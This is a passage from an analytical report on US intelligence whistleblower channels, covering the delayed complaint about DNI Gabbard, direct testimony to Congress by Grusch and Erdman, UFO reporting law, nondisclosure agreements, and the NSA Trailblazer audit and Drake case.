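The employee had a right to take the complaint to the committees even if it was wrong on every point, because the direct route exists for complaints that an IG does not find credible. Warner said that Gabbard had not followed the rules for getting complaints to Congress on time. Dever wrote to Bakaj that Gabbard had followed the law throughout and that the law set no timeline for the guidance. Bakaj and Zaid replied on February 11, accusing Gabbard of deliberately obstructing their client and arguing that no reasonable person would read the law as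 letting a DNI take as long as she liked.

Dever was right that the law sets no deadline for the DNI to reply, which makes it hard to say when Gabbard broke it. But Congress can hardly have meant to create a right that the DNI could defeat by not replying.

### The accused official's control over the guidance

The DNI has a week to forward a complaint that the ICIG finds credible. If the ICIG doubts the complaint, the employee must wait for guidance from the DNI, which may never come. The DNI can therefore delay a doubtful complaint more easily than a credible one, without refusing anything or giving a reason. The conflict-of-interest rule for other agency heads does not cover the DNI.

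At her confirmation hearing, a senator asked Gabbard whether whistleblowers should be able to speak to the Senate Intelligence Committee without their agencies' permission, and she said the answer was "clearly yes". Fox agreed in his written answers to the committee's *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Mr. Christopher Fox* (2025), adding that the urgent-concern process did not require an agency's consent. That is formally true, but an employee who takes classified material to the intelligence committees without the DNI's directions has not followed the procedure and could face prosecution, so silence from the DNI has much the same effect as a refusal.

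In the Ukraine case, Atkinson notified the committees of his unresolved dispute with the DNI within a month of receiving the complaint. The chronology in Fox's letter, as CBS News reports it, includes no such notice before February 2. Fox had told the Senate committee that he would notify Congress only as a last step, after trying the general counsel and then the DNI in person, and he did approach Dever and Gabbard in that order. That approach is sensible for most disputes, but here it meant waiting for the official whom the complaint accused.

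The committees may have known that a complaint existed. Bakaj's letter of November 21, 2025, which renewed the request for guidance, lists both committees as recipients of copies. Bakaj wrote in it that an employee had filed a disclosure, as the law permits, but did not describe the disclosure's contents.

### ODNI's warning to the complainant's lawyer

On February 3, Bakaj told Gabbard in Whistleblower Aid's *Notice of Intent to Contact Congressional Intelligence Committees* (2026) that he would offer the committees an unclassified briefing on February 9 if he had no guidance by February 6. He noted that he was eligible for Top Secret information and asked ODNI to give him access to the material.

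Dever's reply reached Bakaj at 9:01 a.m. on February 9. According to AP, Dever warned that Bakaj or his client could face criminal charges if they improperly revealed classified information in the briefing, and that the complaint's high classification made even an accidental breach more likely. He also blamed the employee for the classification, saying the employee had put highly classified intelligence in the intake form. Bakaj and Zaid answered that the form contained nothing from a restricted program, and that the ICIG's investigators had asked for the secret evidence and explained where to submit it.

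The warning had some basis, because a lawyer who has not read a classified complaint may not know which facts in it are secret and could reveal one in a briefing he believes is unclassified. Security guidance could have reduced that risk, but ODNI had not provided it.

Dever maintained that the employee could tell Congress that the complaint existed, but not what it said. The lawyers pointed out that a separate clause in the statute allows an employee in this position to submit the complaint itself. In Whistleblower Aid's *Matter Concerning Highly Sensitive Intelligence Community Whistleblower Disclosure* (2026), sent on February 9, Bakaj asked the committees to help him get an answer from Gabbard. Two days later, he and Zaid gave ODNI until February 13 and said they might sue. The statute bars judicial review of actions that the DNI takes under the procedure, so a court would first have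 had to decide whether the bar also covers a failure to act.

### Executive privilege and Gabbard's resignation

Warner and Himes wrote to Gabbard on February 24 that the employee still had no guidance, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). The January 30 guidance had only told Fox how to deliver the complaint to the Gang of Eight. ODNI considered this enough to meet its duty to notify Congress. But most members of the two committees are not in the Gang of Eight, and reading a redacted document is no substitute for questioning the person who wrote it. The employee's lawyers also said their client understood the complaint differently from how Fox had described it.

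Members of the Gang of Eight had asked to see the intelligence report behind the complaint. ODNI told them that it could not provide an unredacted copy "due to the assertion of executive privilege". Warner and Himes called the assertion unprecedented for an intelligence report and asked whether Trump had made it himself. They cited press reports, which they could not confirm, that the foreigners had been discussing Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law. They argued that if the press reports were true, the privilege could not apply, because it protects the deliberations of the President and his senior advisers, and Kushner was not a senior official.

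Gabbard resigned, and her last day in office was June 18, 2026, according to *Tulsi Gabbard Makes a Major Move On Her Last Day As DNI* (Bolt, 2026). The duty to provide guidance passed to her successor because it belongs to the office. Six days after she left, Fox submitted a written statement to a closed House hearing on how effective his office was. The unclassified text, *Statement for the Record* (Fox, 2026), does not mention the complaint about her.

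### How independent the ICIG is

The President appoints the ICIG with the Senate's consent and, by law, without regard to party. Only the President can remove the ICIG, and must first give the committees 30 days' notice and specific reasons. But the ICIG works under the "general supervision" of the DNI. Fox told the Senate committee that this did not let a DNI order an investigation or dictate its result, although the DNI could stop one on national security grounds. He also said the ICIG should keep a close relationship with the DNI so that the office's discretionary work supported the DNI's priorities, where appropriate. A close relationship may help an IG get recommendations adopted, but it could make a complaint against the DNI awkward to handle.

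Fox had been a senior adviser to Gabbard and the acting head of an ODNI office. ODNI's *Inspector General* page lists this as his most recent job before the Senate confirmed him on October 7, 2025 (CBS News says late October), so he was probably working for her during the first months of the delay. Once in office, he pressed for the guidance and delivered the complaint, but he also volunteered an opinion that helped Gabbard on a question Johnson had already settled. Neither his earlier job nor his opinion shows that he was biased, but a complainant might reasonably hesitate to bring an accusation against a DNI to her former adviser.

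Gabbard had also placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the ICIG's office on May 9, 2025, according to a Washington Post report that Bakaj and Zaid quote. Kirk continued to report to Gabbard. Representative Stephen Lynch wrote to Johnson that the appointment raised troubling questions about the independence of the ICIG's office. Gabbard's press secretary responded that Kirk had found evidence of politicization there.

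Kirk arrived between the employee's first contact in April and the completed filing on May 21, although the Freedom of the Press Foundation calls him a "mole" whom Gabbard planted after the employee filed the complaint. Gabbard says she learned of the complaint only in June. The timing alone does not connect Kirk's arrival to the complaint. Still, an employee could not be sure that a complaint about Gabbard would be kept from someone who reported to her.

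Gabbard and Crawford both linked Johnson to the Biden administration, under which she had become acting ICIG. She was a career official. In *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*, Greenblatt (2026), a former chair of the inspectors general's joint council, praised her integrity and independence but noted that he did not know the facts of the case. Johnson herself made the finding on which Gabbard's defenders chiefly rely.

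Since January 2025, IGs across the government have had reason to doubt their job security. Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026). *Undoing Accountability*, a report by the advocacy group Public Citizen, says he has removed more IGs than all other presidents combined. In 2025 his administration also put a hold on funding for the joint council, which had objected to the Justice Department's opinion in the Ukraine case.

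Eight of the dismissed IGs, including the Pentagon's, sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Trump had broken the law by removing them without the required notice and reasons. But she declined to reinstate them, partly because he could give the notice and then dismiss them again. The law also protects the ICIG mainly by requiring notice and reasons, so an ICIG removed unlawfully might win in court and still not get the job back.

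### Seven complaints in six months

Because the ICIG alone decides which complaints are urgent, it matters more who holds the post. According to Fox's statement to the House committee, the office received 52 urgent-concern complaints over five fiscal years, or about ten a year. It received seven between October 2025 and March 2026, and sent none of them to the DNI or Congress.

| Outcome | Number | Allegations |
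|---|---|---|
| Not an urgent concern | 3 | An instruction to collect intelligence on Americans; arbitrary use of authority; mishandling of an equal-employment complaint |
| Complainant not eligible | 2 | A defense contractor's sale of products based on Top Secret information to foreign militaries; misconduct in handling a request for an external review panel |
| Withdrawn | 1 | Abuse of authority and misuse of intelligence functions |
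| Still open | 1 | Not published |

Seven cases are too few to show whether the office is too strict. Some outcomes followed plainly from the law. For example, the office rejected the equal-employment complaint as an individual grievance. The contractor case failed because the complainant's employer was not part of the intelligence community, and the office referred the case to the Pentagon's IG and two law enforcement agencies.

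The office's reasoning in the other two "not urgent" decisions is more questionable, because it relied largely on a lack of evidence. In the case about collecting intelligence on Americans, the office cited contradictory witnesses, missing records and testimony that no collection had taken place. In the Gabbard case, Johnson had first asked whether the allegations would be urgent if true, and then separately whether they were credible.

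An employee whose complaint is found urgent but doubtful can still ask to approach the committees, but a finding of "not urgent" ends the process in the office's flowchart. That is stricter than the practice Atkinson described in 2019. In the case about arbitrary use of authority, the office received more evidence after the 14 days had passed. It said it might look further into the matter under its general powers, but the process that leads to Congress had already ended.

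Fox blames some of these problems on agencies that are slow to give his office information. In January 2026, he received an urgent-concern complaint about another agency's investigation of ODNI staff. One of his investigators asked that agency's IG about any related reviews. The IG's office said it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had begun its own review eight days earlier. Fox had to decide on the 14th day without being confident that his team had the evidence it needed.

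Fox has asked Congress for criminal investigators with law enforcement powers, and for authority to set binding rules on how IGs coordinate overlapping cases. These powers might help the ICIG judge complaints in time. But in his House statement and his office's report, he did not propose a deadline for security guidance or suggest that someone other than the DNI should issue it when the complaint is about the DNI.

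## Testifying to Congress directly: the UFO program claims and a CIA officer's 2026 hearing

An intelligence employee can reach Congress without filing an urgent-concern complaint by taking a report straight to one of the intelligence committees, relying on the general right of federal employees to give Congress information, or testifying under a committee's subpoena. These routes can be much faster. In May 2026, CIA officer James Erdman testified in public eight days after a Senate committee subpoenaed him, whereas the complaint about Gabbard took 257 days to reach Congress. But the law is less clear about what a direct witness may say and whether the witness is protected afterwards.

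### Ways to reach Congress without an urgent-concern complaint

The best-protected route is a report to one of the intelligence committees or its members under section 3234 of the U.S. Code. An inspector general does not have to judge the complaint first, and the problem need not be urgent. The report is still protected if the employee makes it orally, off duty or years after the event, or if someone has already disclosed the same information.

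The disclosure must also be "lawful", a term section 3234 does not define. An unclassified report will usually qualify. For classified reports, the section has no instructions on where to meet committee staff or how to carry documents. DeVine writes that Congress has taken steps since 2019 to address whether whistleblowers have clear direction on how to approach it, but clear direction is still lacking for direct classified disclosures. Section 3234 lists disclosures under the urgent-concern procedure separately, which suggests that Congress expected some other reports to its committees to be lawful too. An agency's lawyer could answer that these are only unclassified reports and those the agency has approved.

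Section 7211 of title 5, the U.S. Code's *Employees' right to petition Congress* (2023), is broader. It forbids interference with federal employees' right to give information to either chamber, any committee or any member. It has no exception for intelligence agencies, so on its face a CIA officer could go to any senator. But it does not mention classified information or contractors' staff, and it provides no remedy for an employee whose agency violates it.

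A committee can also subpoena someone to testify. A person who ignores a subpoena risks prosecution for contempt of Congress, so even a willing witness may want one to show an employer who asks why they testified. But a subpoena does not declassify anything. Section 3234 does not mention subpoenas either, so issuing one does not add a committee to the section's list.

Employees may have trouble finding the current rules. ODNI's *Whistleblowing Statutory Protections*, a collection of excerpts, gives section 3234 as it stood before Congress amended it in 2022. An employee who relied on that text would miss the clause the amendments added about lawful disclosures to Congress.

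### Whether Congress needs permission to hear secrets

The constitutional dispute that Congress left open in 1998 affects all of these routes. If the Justice Department is right that staff need official permission to give Congress classified information, section 7211 covers only unclassified information, and a classified report to an intelligence committee is lawful only if the executive branch has authorized it. On the opposing view, a committee may receive classified information about the programs it oversees, and an agency can at most insist on safe handling.

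The 2022 clause favors Congress but does not settle the question. It covers lawful disclosures by employees and bars agencies from treating the reprisal ban as authority to withhold information from Congress. But the clause begins "Consistent with the protection of intelligence sources and methods", which an agency could cite in almost any classified case.

Section 798 of title 18 makes it a crime to reveal secrets about codes and intercepted communications, but it exempts information that someone gives "upon lawful demand" to a regularly constituted committee of either chamber. An NSA analyst who answered a committee's subpoena would therefore have a good defense under that section. Section 793, which covers defense information more widely, has no such exemption. It forbids giving the information to anyone "not entitled to receive it", and Congress and the executive branch disagree about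 whether a committee is entitled to it.

An employee's protection therefore depends partly on which committee they choose. The intelligence committees routinely receive secrets of this kind, so an agency would struggle to argue that they weren't entitled to the information. They do most of their work in private, while a homeland security or oversight committee is more likely to hold a public hearing, but its witnesses have weaker protection. If a senator at the hearing also sat on the intelligence committee, the witness could argue that a permitted recipient had heard the testimony. It would be safer to give the same account to the intelligence committee or the ICIG as well.

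### David Grusch's claims about UFO programs

David Grusch, a former intelligence official, claims that the government has hidden programs to recover and study craft of non-human origin. He first gave classified information about unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the government's current term for UFOs, to the Pentagon's IG. According to The Black Vault's *DoD IG Releases Final UAP Whistleblower Reprisal Report* (2026), he then signed a complaint to the ICIG dated May 25, 2022 that combined an urgent concern with an allegation of reprisal. He alleged "numerous adverse security clearance actions" after his report to the Pentagon's IG.

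The ICIG found the complaint "credible and urgent" in July 2022, according to a 2023 report by the news site The Debrief, cited by The Black Vault. Such a finding would be weak evidence that the programs exist, because the credibility test is easy to meet. The date is also slightly puzzling, since a July finding would have missed the 14-day limit unless Grusch supplied the classified part some time after May 25.

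In July 2023, Grusch testified under oath at a public hearing of a House Oversight subcommittee. The Oversight Committee is not on the section 3234 list, but Grusch had already reported to the ICIG, who is on it. He had left the government, so his old agency could no longer demote or dismiss him. He declined to give classified details in the open session and offered to provide them in a closed one. A serving employee could also report to the ICIG before testifying, but would take a greater risk at the public hearing.

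### A reporting law for one subject

Congress created a separate channel for UFO reports in the defense act for fiscal 2023, which became law on December 23, 2022. The provision, *Unidentified anomalous phenomena reporting procedures*, is now section 3373b of title 50 of the U.S. Code. It required the Pentagon's UFO office, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), to set up a secure system for receiving reports about UAP events and related government or contractor programs. The law's protection extends to people who allege secret reverse-engineering programs, as Guthrie (2025) notes in the *Harvard National Security Journal*. The Pentagon had 180 days to describe the system to the defense and intelligence committees and publish guidance on using it.

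A report made through the system is an "authorized disclosure", which "shall not be subject to a nondisclosure agreement" that the person has signed, according to the text on congress.wiki. The law's definition of such an agreement, reproduced on CustomsMobile, includes any written or oral agreement, order or other means that could be read as a legal constraint on reporting. A manager therefore cannot get around the law by swearing someone to secrecy orally. The law also treats an authorized disclosure as complying with the classification rules and forbids reprisal for making one, including the loss of a clearance.

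If officials determine that a report concerns a secret program that the defense or intelligence committees were never clearly told about, the Secretary of Defense has 72 hours to inform those committees and the congressional leadership. Because the Secretary must tell Congress and the whistleblower speaks only to AARO, the whistleblower does not need security guidance. But AARO is part of the Pentagon, so a person who suspects the Pentagon of hiding a program has to report it to a Pentagon office.

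According to PolicyRisk's summary of the definition, the protection also covers only reports made through the system. Someone who describes the same program to a congressional committee instead has not made an authorized disclosure, and their nondisclosure agreement still applies. The design is not specific to UFOs, so Congress could reuse it for other kinds of secret programs.

### The Pentagon IG's report on a UFO complainant

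On January 7, 2026, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2026) released a redacted report on a reprisal claim by someone who had reported UAP matters to it. The Black Vault, which had requested the records, considers it highly likely that the complainant is Grusch but acknowledges that the records do not prove it. The dates match, and the layout of the two complaints suggests that the same law firm drafted both.

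| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 3, 2022 | The complainant's new agency finds him eligible for Top Secret information, relying on an earlier Defense Department decision |
| June 2, 2022 | The agency suspends his access to classified information |
| August 2, 2022 | He files a reprisal complaint with the Pentagon's IG, which defers it |
| August 29, 2022 | The agency proposes to revoke his eligibility and puts him on paid leave |
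| December 12, 2022 | An official signs the final revocation |
| January 10, 2023 | An appeals board restores his eligibility by a unanimous vote |
| February 17, 2023 | He files a reprisal complaint again |
| February 2025 | The IG closes the case |

The IG agreed that the complainant had made four protected disclosures. It found that the security staff who proposed the revocation in August did not know about the disclosures, so these could not have contributed to the proposal. The official who signed the revocation in December had heard that the complainant was claiming to be a whistleblower, and the IG counted the disclosures as a contributing factor in her decision. But it concluded that she would have revoked his eligibility anyway because of past security incidents and a new finding of misconduct. On this point, it held the agency to "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard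 than agencies usually face in clearance cases.

Staff messages support the finding about August. On September 29, after an adjudicator had drafted the final letter, one colleague asked another on what grounds the complainant could claim to be a whistleblower, and the other did not know. In November, a manager held the letter back because the complainant had an upcoming meeting and the agency did not want "the optics to be terrible". An official estimated that the board overturns about a third of the revocations it hears, so its reversal in this case is not strong evidence of reprisal either.

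Other parts of the report are less convincing. The IG found that nobody outside the security office had influenced that office's decision, but the new misconduct finding came from outside the office. The redactions hide who made that finding and what they knew about the disclosures. The analysis also covers only the August proposal and the December revocation, although the IG's chronology includes the suspension in June.

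The complainant had also alleged that several agencies blocked his access to special access programs. The IG decided that such refusals do not affect a person's eligibility for classified information, so it did not treat them as clearance reprisals under PPD-19. It also did not find a significant change in his duties, partly because only 20 percent of them required the access. By this reasoning, an agency could bar employees from the program they had reported and not be found to have retaliated, as long as the employees kept their clearances and most of their duties.

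Losing access can also stop an employee from making a report. Officials recalled that the complainant had to regain some access before he could speak to a person or office whose name the IG redacted. One official, who called the situation "goofy", had earlier received a request for a one-time waiver so that the complainant could discuss a program the agency had never cleared him for.

### James Erdman's testimony under subpoena

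Erdman, a senior CIA operations officer, testified to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on May 13, 2026. His written testimony is attached to a letter from Rand Paul, the committee's chairman, and Ron Johnson, who chairs its investigations subcommittee (Paul and Johnson, 2026). Erdman had spent a year on the Director's Initiatives Group, a task force that Gabbard created in April 2025 to carry out the President's orders on declassification and other intelligence matters. He alleged that the CIA had withheld documents from the task force, illegally monitored its members' computers and phones, and retaliated against analysts who thought COVID-19 had come from a laboratory.

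At the hearing, Erdman also said that the CIA had taken from Gabbard's office about 40 boxes of files on the Kennedy assassination and MKUltra, the agency's Cold War experiments on human subjects. The same day, Representative Anna Paulina Luna gave the agency 24 hours to return them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Luna threatens subpoena after whistleblower says CIA seized JFK and MKUltra files* (2026). The next day, CIA staff told her and a colleague that they had not taken any documents back, according to an opinion column published by Blaze Media (2026). ODNI has said it is investigating the alleged surveillance (*ODNI Says It's Investigating Allegations CIA Spied on Gabbard Task Force*, from the news outlet NTD).

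The CIA objected to the hearing. Its spokeswoman, Liz Lyons, said the committee had acted in bad faith by subpoenaing an officer without notifying the agency, even though the committee already had his closed-door testimony, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. Fox News' *Top 4 explosive moments* (2026) also describes an earlier interview in a classified setting. Paul replied that closed-door testimony is not oversight, according to Townhall (2026). The CIA had a reasonable interest in checking that its officer would not reveal secrets in public, but requiring committees to always notify the agency first would also give it time to pressure a witness.

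Lyons added that Erdman was "not appearing as a whistleblower" but in response to a subpoena. Erdman had called himself a whistleblower in his testimony, and The Daily Signal's *How CIA Management Failed During the COVID-19 Pandemic* says he appeared voluntarily as well as under subpoena. Section 3234 does not make this distinction, and a witness does not lose protection because a committee compelled the testimony.

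A stronger legal objection is that the homeland security committee is not on the section's list of recipients. If the CIA punished Erdman for his public testimony, he would have to rely on the clause about lawful disclosures to Congress, or on section 7211, which provides no remedy. His case would be better if he had also given the information to the ICIG or an intelligence committee.

Paul and Johnson tried to make up for this. On May 14, they wrote to the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, that they expected "no retaliatory action of any kind" against Erdman. They asked Ratcliffe to read the testimony himself and sent a copy of the letter to Fox, the ICIG. The letter does not bind Ratcliffe, but it could help Erdman in a reprisal case because it would be hard for Ratcliffe to claim he didn't know about the testimony. The Pentagon's IG, for example, can infer that a disclosure contributed to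 a punishment if the responsible official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterwards.

Erdman had allies that most whistleblowers lack. The DNI's own task force had recruited him, and he presented his testimony as support for the President's orders. Most importantly, the committee's chairman wanted the hearing. An employee who accuses the President or the DNI would also need a chairman willing to issue a subpoena, since members of the minority party usually cannot issue one on their own.

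### Secrecy agreements and the notice of whistleblower rights

Employees may not use these routes if they believe their nondisclosure agreement forbids it. A civil-service rule prohibits enforcing agreements that lack a notice of whistleblower rights, but it does not cover the NSA. The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 separately requires a similar notice in the government's nondisclosure agreements, including the standard form for people with access to classified information.

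In August 2026, an inspector general reported that the NSA's non-disclosure agreements lacked provisions on whistleblower rights (Wagner, 2026, *NSA's non-disclosure agreements lack whistleblower-rights provisions*). The agency also routinely fails to educate its workers about their rights (Wagner, 2026, *Watchdog*). The omission does not take those rights away, and it may make the agreements harder to enforce. But an analyst who reads only the agreement could reasonably conclude that talking to an intelligence committee would violate it.

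The Office of Personnel Management has proposed a standard nondisclosure agreement for employees across the government. In June, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi expressed "serious concern" about how it would affect whistleblowers (Wagner, 2026, in *NDA proposal for feds draws scrutiny on Capitol Hill*). In September, while the administration was still considering the proposal, Virginia Democrats put forward a bill that would let federal whistleblowers sue if an agency disciplined them for violating such an agreement (Wagner, 2026, in *Bill would let federal whistleblowers sue if disciplined over violating NDAs*).

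A standard agreement could help if it included the full notice, because every employee would then see it. But people who never handle secrets would also be asked to promise silence, and some might think the promise bars them from reporting wrongdoing.

### The change of committee control in January 2027

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3 and will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Jim Himes, who will chair the House Intelligence Committee, told Reuters that he will investigate what he called retaliatory firings in the intelligence agencies (*House Democrats to investigate Trump's handling of US spy agencies*, The Straits Times, 2026). House Democrats also want to find out whether analysts have censored themselves to avoid retaliation. Himes said he had reviewed an official survey showing that intelligence staff had begun to feel "very real political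 pressure" in 2025.

Employees with complaints about the Trump administration will therefore be more likely to find a chairman who wants to hear from them. Himes's committee is also on the section 3234 list of recipients. Paul and Johnson will lose their chairmanships and much of their power to follow up on their warning to the CIA about Erdman. A witness who testifies to a friendly committee in 2027 could face the same problem, because control of the committee may change again while the witness still works for the agency.

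## A technical warning inside the NSA: the Trailblazer program

In September 2002, three retired NSA engineers and a congressional staff member told the Pentagon's IG that the NSA was wasting money on Trailblazer, a large program for analyzing digital communications, and had rejected a smaller system that already worked. In December 2004, the IG's auditors agreed with their main criticism. The NSA disputed the findings and continued Trailblazer. In 2007, the FBI searched the homes of all four complainants and of Thomas Drake, the NSA executive who had been the auditors' key source.

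### Two systems for the same problem

By the mid-1990s the NSA's largely analog systems could not keep up with the growth of digital communications. Three NSA veterans, Bill Binney, Ed Loomis and Kirk Wiebe, built a system called ThinThread to solve this problem. Pat Eddington, a former CIA analyst who sued for the records of the case, writes for the Cato Institute that they had a working prototype by 1999. ThinThread searched metadata, the records of who contacted whom, for links between suspects, and discarded what was irrelevant. If a foreign target communicated with an American, the system would separate and encrypt that traffic to protect the American's privacy. Diane Roark, who worked for the Republicans on the House Intelligence Committee, helped the project get about $3 million.

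Michael Hayden, the NSA's new director, preferred Trailblazer and signed its charter in March 2000. The DoD Inspector General's audit report, *Requirements for the TRAILBLAZER and THINTHREAD Systems* (2004), describes Trailblazer as an integrated system, made largely of commercial technology, that the NSA expected to start operating in fiscal 2009. In his memoir, which Eddington quotes, Hayden called it "more a venture capital fund than a single program". He wanted a common design that the whole agency could use to take in signals, sort them, store the important ones and retrieve them quickly.

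The NSA stopped developing ThinThread three weeks before the attacks of September 11, 2001. Its developers and Roark have argued ever since that the program could have prevented the attacks. According to Eddington, neither Congress's joint inquiry nor the 9/11 Commission examined the claim.

### The 2002 complaint

Binney, Loomis and Wiebe retired at the end of October 2001. They failed to get a hearing from the joint inquiry, and in September 2002 they and Roark complained to the Pentagon IG's hotline. The Intercept's *Vindication for Edward Snowden From a New Player in NSA Whistleblowing Saga* (2016) reports that Drake also signed the complaint but asked the IG to keep him anonymous because he still worked at the NSA. Eddington names only the other four as complainants, and the IG's records describe Drake as a source for the audit.

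The audit report lists four allegations. The first three are that Trailblazer wasted money, that the NSA disregarded solutions to urgent national security needs, and that the agency modified or suppressed studies. The government has blacked out the amount allegedly wasted and most of the fourth allegation.

None of the legible allegations concerns privacy. The Washington Examiner's *Claim* says the complainants feared that Trailblazer, which it calls a $3.8 billion telephone surveillance program, was "being used illegally". But Trailblazer was still years from operating in 2002. The complainants' privacy concerns make more sense as objections to STELLAR WIND, the warrantless surveillance program that followed the 2001 attacks. According to Loomis, the NSA used parts of ThinThread in that program but left out the software that protected Americans.

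The complainants alleged wasted money and suppressed studies, which an IG plainly had the power to investigate. If they had said only that ThinThread was the better design, the NSA could have called the dispute an ordinary disagreement with management.

### How the auditors judged a technical dispute

The auditors worked from April 2003 to May 2004 and issued their report on December 15, 2004, about 27 months after the complaint. A hotline complaint has no equivalent of the 14-day deadline for urgent concerns.

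The IG's technical staff helped the auditors with the engineering questions, and the auditors could also draw on several earlier reviews by specialists. One of these, ordered by the House Intelligence Committee, had already concluded in July 2001 that Trailblazer was poorly executed. The NSA's own IG reported in September 2004 on improperly based cost increases and excessive labor rates in a Trailblazer contract.

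Drake first raised his concerns with senior NSA officials and then with members of Congress and their staff. From January 2003 he gave the auditors test reports and emails about both systems. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Whistleblower Reprisal Investigation*, a report on Drake's later claim of retaliation, the audit team said his help let them obtain information that the staff of the two programs did not readily provide.

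The auditors' two main conclusions are legible in the version that the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, obtained in June 2011. POGO's *Inspector General's Report Backs NSA Whistleblower's Allegations of Waste* quotes their finding that the NSA was "inefficiently using resources" on a system that could not fully exploit the digital intelligence available to analysts. It also quotes their finding that the agency might be developing a "less capable" long-term solution that would take longer and cost significantly more. The second conclusion is a warning about risk, since Trailblazer was not yet finished.

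The report also contains evidence that ThinThread was not ready for wide use. In March 2002 a test team found that its developers worked effectively but had written little documentation and had too few staff to install it at more sites. The system had no clearly stated goals, so nobody could tell whether it had succeeded. Users could report a fault only if they knew somebody on the team. The testers thought some of these gaps put deployment at serious risk, though more staff and better procedures could have fixed most of them.

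Hayden's memoir and the audit differ on several points:

| Question | Hayden's answer | What the auditors recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Did ThinThread produce useful intelligence? | A prototype took months to train on one target and gave too many false positives | An analyst who had used it said it gave him data he could not get before |
| Could it serve the whole agency? | It "just wouldn't scale" | The auditors disagreed, according to Eddington |
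| Was it legal? | NSA lawyers said no system could legally do this with Americans' data | The NSA's lawyers gave the auditors an account that, according to Eddington, contradicts Hayden's |

Eddington is a firm critic of Hayden, and outsiders cannot check much of the technical evidence. He counted some 100 redacted paragraphs in the 2011 release, 80 of them marked unclassified, and won a somewhat fuller version in 2017. An IG can therefore investigate a technical dispute competently and still leave the public unable to tell who was right. The Intercept's *Former CIA Analyst Sues Defense Department to Vindicate NSA Whistleblowers* (2017) describes the central question Drake raised about technology and privacy as unresolved.

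### What the NSA did with the findings

The NSA rejected two of the auditors' six recommendations and accepted the other four in part. Its director replied that the world's most advanced experts in codes and signals had assessed the situation and that he was confident in the agency's approach. NSA managers complained that the draft report left out significant information and was wrong or misleading in places.

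The NSA was slow to act even on a recommendation it had partly accepted. The auditors wanted a team to assess Trailblazer's demonstration system before Milestone B, the decision whether to move the program into full development. In August 2004 the NSA said an independent team would finish in time for the decision that December. When the final report came out in December, the assessment had not begun. In February 2005 the NSA was still forming the team and promised results by the end of May.

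By then the NSA had postponed Milestone B until late in fiscal 2005, but it attributed the delay to advice from a separate panel that its director had appointed. The office in charge of the program was also setting up the supposedly independent team. The IG could only make recommendations, so it could not prevent this.

The NSA abandoned Trailblazer in 2006. The audit may have contributed, but in its formal replies the NSA promised only further assessment. The complainants had reached the right investigators and persuaded them, but the program still ran for about four years after their warning.

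### The searches and Drake's reprisal claim

In July 2007, FBI agents searched the homes of Binney, Loomis, Wiebe and Roark while investigating who had told The New York Times about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping. Prosecutors never charged any of the four. On November 28 the FBI searched Drake's home.

NSA security staff had identified Drake while investigating a series of articles in the Baltimore Sun. He told the FBI that he had given a Sun reporter unclassified information, and acknowledged that some of it might have been classified. His earlier disclosures to the auditors did not protect him for passing information to the reporter. Prosecutors charged him with ten felonies but dropped the charges in 2011, when he pleaded guilty to the misdemeanor of exceeding his authorized use of a government computer. According to POGO, most of the Espionage Act charges concerned documents associated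 with his cooperation with the audit.

By then Drake had lost his career. The NSA suspended his access to classified information on the day of the search, put him on paid leave the next day, and in April 2008 moved to revoke his clearance and dismiss him. He resigned two days later. In December 2010 his representatives complained to the Pentagon's IG that the NSA had punished him for helping the auditors. The IG would not investigate while Drake faced prosecution, and did not open a case until March 2012.

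The IG agreed that Drake had made protected disclosures to the auditors but found that those disclosures had not influenced the NSA's decisions. The officials who made the decisions testified that they had not known about his role in the audit and had followed the agency's usual practice for employees under FBI investigation. That explanation is plausible for 2007 and 2008, given what Drake had told the FBI about the reporter.

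The IG refused to examine Drake's claim that the NSA had steadily reduced his duties in 2004 and 2005, ruling that it was impractical to investigate events that old. This was a serious omission because the auditors were finishing their work in those years, when managers had the most obvious motive to retaliate. Common Dreams' *Sharp Criticism Follows Rejection of NSA Whistleblower's Retaliation Claim* (2015) objects that the IG reviewed only five months of a ten-year complaint. The South China Morning Post reports that the NSA denied retaliating.

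### John Crane's allegations about the IG's office

Many of the auditors' sources feared reprisal by management from the start and asked them not to reveal their names. But the NSA had announced the audit to its staff by email in December 2002, and the auditors worked from a temporary office at its headquarters. Drake visited them about 12 times in 18 months, using his badge to leave the main complex and enter their space. He believed that the NSA knew he was helping them and was monitoring his emails to them. The agency could identify an employee in that position even if no one in the IG's office named him.

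In May 2016, John Crane, a former assistant inspector general at the Pentagon, publicly alleged that officials in the IG's office had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department, withheld and perhaps destroyed evidence after Drake was indicted, and lied about it to a federal judge. Government Executive (2016), which reported the allegations, adds that Crane had lost his job in 2013 after 25 years in government. Techdirt reports that Crane saw unmistakable similarities between the indictment and what Drake had told the IG's staff in confidence.

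When Drake's defense lawyers asked for documents about his cooperation with the audit, the Justice Department told the judge that most of the paper copies no longer existed. It said the IG's office had destroyed them under "a standard document destruction policy", according to Truthout's *Possible Pentagon Destruction of Evidence in NSA Leak Case Probed*. Lawyers who later represented Drake alleged that the destruction broke normal policy and was meant to impede the criminal case.

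The Intercept reports that the Office of Special Counsel found a "substantial likelihood" that Pentagon officials had broken laws or rules. In March 2016, the office referred the matter to the Justice Department's inspector general, who finished investigating in April 2018 and found no evidence that the Pentagon inspector general's office had improperly destroyed documents related to the audit.

A new Special Counsel, Henry Kerner, closed the case that September and called the findings reasonable, according to Government Executive's *Pentagon IG Staff Cleared of Misconduct Charges, Anti-Semitism* (2018). His staff had been concerned about how the Pentagon IG's office preserved documents, but he accepted that its officials had corrected their wrong statements about the destruction of documents. Henry Shelley, the office's former general counsel and one of the people Crane accused, said he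 was "ultimately vindicated of all allegations". Crane accused the investigators of shielding misconduct by IGs and of not using their full powers.

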